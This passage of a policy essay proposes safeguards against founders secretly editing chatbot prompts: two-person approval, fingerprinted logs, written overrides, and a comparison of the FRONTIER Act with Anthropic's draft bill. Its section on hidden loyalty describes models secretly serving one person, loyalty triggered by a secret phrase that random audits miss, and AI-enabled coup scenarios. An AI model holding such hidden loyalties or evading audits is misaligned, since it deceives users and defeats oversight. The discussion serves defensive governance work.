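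Switching off a chatbot that is insulting people should not have to wait for review. The authority could approve certain emergency actions in advance, such as restoring a recent prompt or disabling a feature, and review each use the next morning.

### Two approvals and a permanent log

Change control would deal with the midnight edit most directly. xAI promised something like this in May 2025. A full set of rules for system prompts could work as follows:

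1. The chatbot accepts instructions only from one protected file.
2. Anyone who wants to change the file submits the new text with a reason.
3. A short set of automated tests compares the chatbot's answers before and after the edit.
4. A second person, who doesn't report to the first, approves or refuses the change.
5. The system records the text, both names and the time, and automatically publishes the new prompt.

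The two-person rule applies to the founder too. An administrator could get around it by switching it off, so switching it off must also require two people.

To reveal changes to the log, the system can give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later alters an entry, its fingerprint and all later ones change. An auditor who keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint outside the company can then detect the change. The fingerprints don't show whether the reasons recorded in the log are true.

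The rule also has to cover software that adds to the prompt. xAI said that a software update in July 2025 added retired instructions to Grok's prompt. A company can catch such changes by checking the prompt just before the model receives it. If the fixed part of the prompt doesn't match the approved file, the system uses the last approved version and alerts someone.

In the example, the engineer submits the founder's line at 11:05, and the second person refuses it because it conflicts with the company's published promise of neutral answers. If the second person approves it instead, it might go live by 11:20, and journalists could read it at 11:21. Publication would probably discourage the founder from asking for some edits.

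The founder could also fire the approver who refused and appoint someone more cooperative. The company can make this harder by requiring the board's consent to dismiss or transfer an approver within, say, a year of a refusal. That would protect approvers at a company with an independent board, but much less so where the founder chooses the directors.

Critics can reasonably worry that two approvals would slow urgent fixes, but a rollback doesn't need new text. One person could be free to restore any prompt that passed review in the past 30 days, as long as a second person checks it afterwards. Two exceptions would matter:

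- A company must remove prompts from the list if it withdrew them because they caused harm. Otherwise a hurried engineer could bring back the problem.
- Restoring an old prompt must not remove a newer safeguard without a second approval. If the company added instructions about suicide on Thursday, going back to Wednesday's prompt would delete them.

Sometimes no earlier version is safe, for instance when users discover a flaw that every version shares. One person could then switch off the affected feature while two people write a fix. These rules mostly answer the objection about urgent fixes.

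Post-training needs approvals at two points. Before training, someone outside the team would check the examples, the instructions to raters, and the weight of each reward signal. Before release, reviewers would compare the finished model with a fixed older version. A founder can't normally retrain a model in an hour, so reviewers have more time than they do with a prompt change. But a founder can change the raters' instructions in minutes and affect a model that comes out weeks later, so those instructions should be kept in the same log as the prompts.

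### Written overrides and the case for founders

A company could instead let the founder overrule reviewers, but only in writing. The reviewer would record the objection, and the founder would sign a short statement explaining why the change should go ahead. The system would then release the change and immediately send the objection and the statement to the board or a regulator.

The midnight edit would go live perhaps twenty minutes after the founder's text message, but the founder could no longer say that an employee had acted alone. In an emergency, the founder could order the rollback first and sign the statement the next day.

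This design accounts for the best argument for leaving decisions with founders, which is that they answer for the product and reviewers don't. New Mexico sued Musk personally, not the employees who tested Grok. Reviewers also have a reason to be too cautious, because people may blame them for approving a harmful change, but hardly anyone notices when they block a good one. A founder who has spent years on a product may also understand it better than someone who sees one proposed edit.

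The argument is strong for ordinary product decisions. Someone has to decide whether a chatbot should be chatty or formal, and a safety reviewer has no special claim to make that decision. The argument is weaker when a change could harm people who had no say in choosing the founder. A founder with most of the votes doesn't really answer to the other shareholders, and courts usually act long after the harm. So the argument doesn't justify letting a founder remove a safeguard in secret.

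Written overrides could fail in other ways. A manager might persuade the reviewer to soften the objection before anyone sends it, which is close to what reportedly happened to Google's Bard reviewers. Reviewers should be able to file their part directly with whoever receives the override. A company could also send its directors so many overrides, say 500 a month, that nobody reads them, so the rule should cover serious objections and not every disagreement about wording.

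At a company whose founder controls the board, the signed override would need to go to someone other than the board. The company could send it to a regulator or publish it with security details removed. Either would discourage some edits, though a founder who is proud of an edit might still sign.

### Licensed evaluators and the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House, which would require a form of outside review for the largest AI companies. Its strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization, a licensed firm that assesses whether the company's safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate.

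A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these evaluators after finding them independent of the AI industry. An earlier draft would have given this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body, according to Cybersecurity Dive. At least every six months, the evaluator would send a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so executives couldn't rewrite the government's copy first. The company would then have 14 days to tell the evaluator how it planned to respond. The evaluator would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on that plan, and the company would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary. A company that rejected the evaluator's advice would therefore leave a record with the government, which is close to a written override.

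If an evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The company could demand a hearing and then go to court.

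Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Politico obtained the draft and published it in October 2026. The two proposals differ most on who may evaluate a company and who can stop a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organizations that the Under Secretary licenses | Organizations that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
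| Who pays | The company retains the evaluator, under conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary would write | The company may pay, if payment doesn't depend on the results |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Who can update the standards | The Under Secretary | Only Congress |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the draft's rules on payment. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and meet thresholds for casualties and damage like those in California's SB 53.

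Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that self-certification would let companies shop for lenient evaluators. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Calvin, the Encode lawyer, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of leaving it available.

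Anthropic called the draft's policies "sensible". Four days after the leak, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had since said it would revise some of the wording on state laws. There is a reasonable case for having a judge decide, because the Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee and could use a safety order to punish a company that the president dislikes. But a judge would need time to understand a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act's expiring orders seem a better compromise, since the Secretary could act quickly but could not keep a model off the market indefinitely without new findings.

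Companies could still capture their evaluators under either proposal, because an evaluator has a reason to please a company that pays it. The FRONTIER Act would counter this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an evaluator's license if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The evaluator could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and that the company had ignored its advice, which gives evaluators a good reason to document problems. But the bill would also protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the fear of losing a license would have to be the main deterrent to lax evaluation.

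Neither proposal would cover the midnight edit. The FRONTIER Act has rules for a "substantial modification", which means a significant change in a model's deployment that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A line about newspapers wouldn't qualify. For the same reason, the act wouldn't delay an emergency rollback.

The bill might still expose a weak safety team. It would require annual audits of whether companies follow their safety frameworks, and auditors would have to assess how much power the responsible senior staff really have. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety cannot refuse the founder.

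Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it licenses evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

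### Loyalty hidden in a model

A founder who wanted the chatbot's lasting support could try to train it to be loyal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, partly by building systems with secret loyalties. Such a system would appear to serve everyone while advancing one person's interests. According to the paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaders within AI projects pose the greatest risk, and a company could copy a whole AI workforce from a few compromised systems.

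The line the founder added to the prompt at midnight is a crude version of this. It favors the company, but anyone with access to the prompt can read it, which wouldn't be true of a loyalty instilled in post-training. The three researchers recommend that companies set rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider, so that one compromised model couldn't control all of them.

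One simple test is to give a model the same task twice, changing only who benefits. An auditor might ask it to review a contract that favors the founder, then an identical contract that favors a stranger. If the model finds fewer problems in the first, the auditor has reason to look further. A difference wouldn't prove that someone had deliberately made the model loyal to the founder, since xAI said that Grok 4 looked up Musk's views without anyone telling it to.

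Rare behavior is much harder to find. Suppose a model favors the founder in only one of every 10,000 situations, and auditors test it on situations chosen at random. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once is:

after 1,000 tests: 1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 10%

after 30,000 tests: 1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 95%

If a model's hidden loyalty appears only after a secret phrase, random tests will almost certainly miss it. Auditors would therefore also need the training data and a log of everyone who changed it. Two-person approval also helps, because the founder would need an accomplice outside the training team. People who already trusted one another could still get a hidden loyalty through review.

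### Reviewers with preferences of their own

Reviewers can abuse their position too. The second person might block the midnight edit because they dislike the founder's politics, or approve an equally slanted line that suits their own. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong described a cynical version, in which leaders install their allies to supervise AI companies and call it protection. The commenter didn't endorse this view, but people who fear a rival's control may well seek more control themselves.

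The best reply is to separate setting the rules from applying them. The founder and the board could decide openly that the chatbot should be neutral, conservative or anything else the law allows. Reviewers would check each edit against that published policy and, to refuse one, would have to cite the part it breaks. The founder could appeal a refusal to a different reviewer. The founder could also change the policy, but only in public and before changing the prompt.

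This wouldn't remove bias. A word such as "neutral" leaves room for judgment, and reviewers with similar politics may all make the same mistake without noticing. Bias is a bigger problem in reviewing political answers, where people disagree about what counts as harm, than in testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon, where they disagree much less. Reviewers should therefore have narrower power to stop political edits than to stop dangerous models, and oversight of political edits should rely more on publication.

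### A founder who can change the rules

A controlling founder can agree to any of these internal rules and later abolish it. Musk could replace SpaceX's directors if they insisted on keeping a two-person rule, and Zuckerberg could do the same at Meta. The founder would have to remove the rule before making the midnight edit alone, which could take longer than an hour and attract attention. But a founder willing to spend a few weeks on it could get the rule removed.

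A rule can bind such a founder only if someone outside the company can enforce it. A company could sign a contract with an attorney general, as OpenAI did over its safety committee, or a large customer could require a permanent log of prompt changes. These contracts work only if the outsider notices a breach and is prepared to act. They also need a clause that stops the company from changing the rule without the outsider's consent. OpenAI's agreement with California has no such clause.

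Legislation is harder for a founder to undo, although companies can lobby to weaken it. A law could require large chatbot companies to keep permanent records of the instructions they give their chatbots and of who approved them, without giving the government a say in the chatbots' answers. In the United States, a duty to publish those records might face a First Amendment challenge. A duty to keep them for courts and investigators would probably be easier to defend, and it would still preserve a founder's text message requesting an edit and the name of whoever approved it.
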